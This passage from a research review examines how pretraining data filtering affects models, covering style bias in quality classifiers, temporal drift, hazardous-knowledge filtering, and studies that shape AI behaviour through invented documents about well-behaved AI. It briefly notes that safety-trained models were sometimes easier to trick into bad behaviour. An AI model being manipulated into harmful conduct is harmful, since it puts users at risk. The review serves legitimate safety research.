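There is less evidence about the filters that developers use now. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia and showed that FineWeb-Edu's classifier still gives higher scores to a certain style of writing. It probably gives lower scores to dialect and casual English too, but they did not compare groups of writers. For people who write in other languages, the English filter matters far more than any quality score, because it removes their pages however well written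 they are.

### What survives post-training

Models score lower on tests from years further from their pretraining text, and later training doesn't fully remove this effect. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each model on five tasks, such as summarising news or identifying an article's publisher, using examples from particular years. Scores fell by 0.4 points on average for every year between the pretraining text and the test, even when the task examples came from the same year as the test.

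Older pretraining text sometimes worked better than newer text. After further training on news from 2010, the model pretrained on text up to 2013 identified the publisher of other 2010 articles 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the model pretrained on text up to 2022. But scores fell faster when the test was newer than the pretraining text than when it was older. Models with 20 million parameters showed almost no effect, so larger models may be more sensitive to the age of their text. Turning a base model into an assistant involves much broader training than teaching it a single task, and might weaken the effect further.

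Hazardous knowledge also stays out of a filtered model unless someone puts a lot of effort into teaching it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because precise facts come from a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't infer the facts. A model can learn a tendency, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, from almost any text because it requires no precise knowledge. They offer this hypothesis to explain why filtering worked for biology when two other teams had disappointing results with toxic text. In those studies, safety-trained models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour if their pretraining text had been filtered.

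Evidence on how models behave as AI systems suggests that data selection can change more than accuracy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether a model behaves worse after training on many texts in which AI systems behave badly. The researchers added invented documents about well-behaved AI to the training text, and in some versions also filtered out existing discussion of AI. Filtering improved the base models slightly more, but the difference largely disappeared after post-training. They concluded that filtering wasn't worth the effort or the risk of losing useful text.

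Post-training doesn't always match the effect of labelling text throughout pretraining, however. Korbak and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary pretraining followed by further training on labelled text. In the experiment on personal information, labelling from the start gave a score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when labels were used for only the second half of training and 0.0023 when they were used for only the last tenth. The models were very small, and the later training was simpler than what companies do now.

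Developers can combine data selection with post-training without settling which matters more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, then using post-training to teach the model to respond safely.
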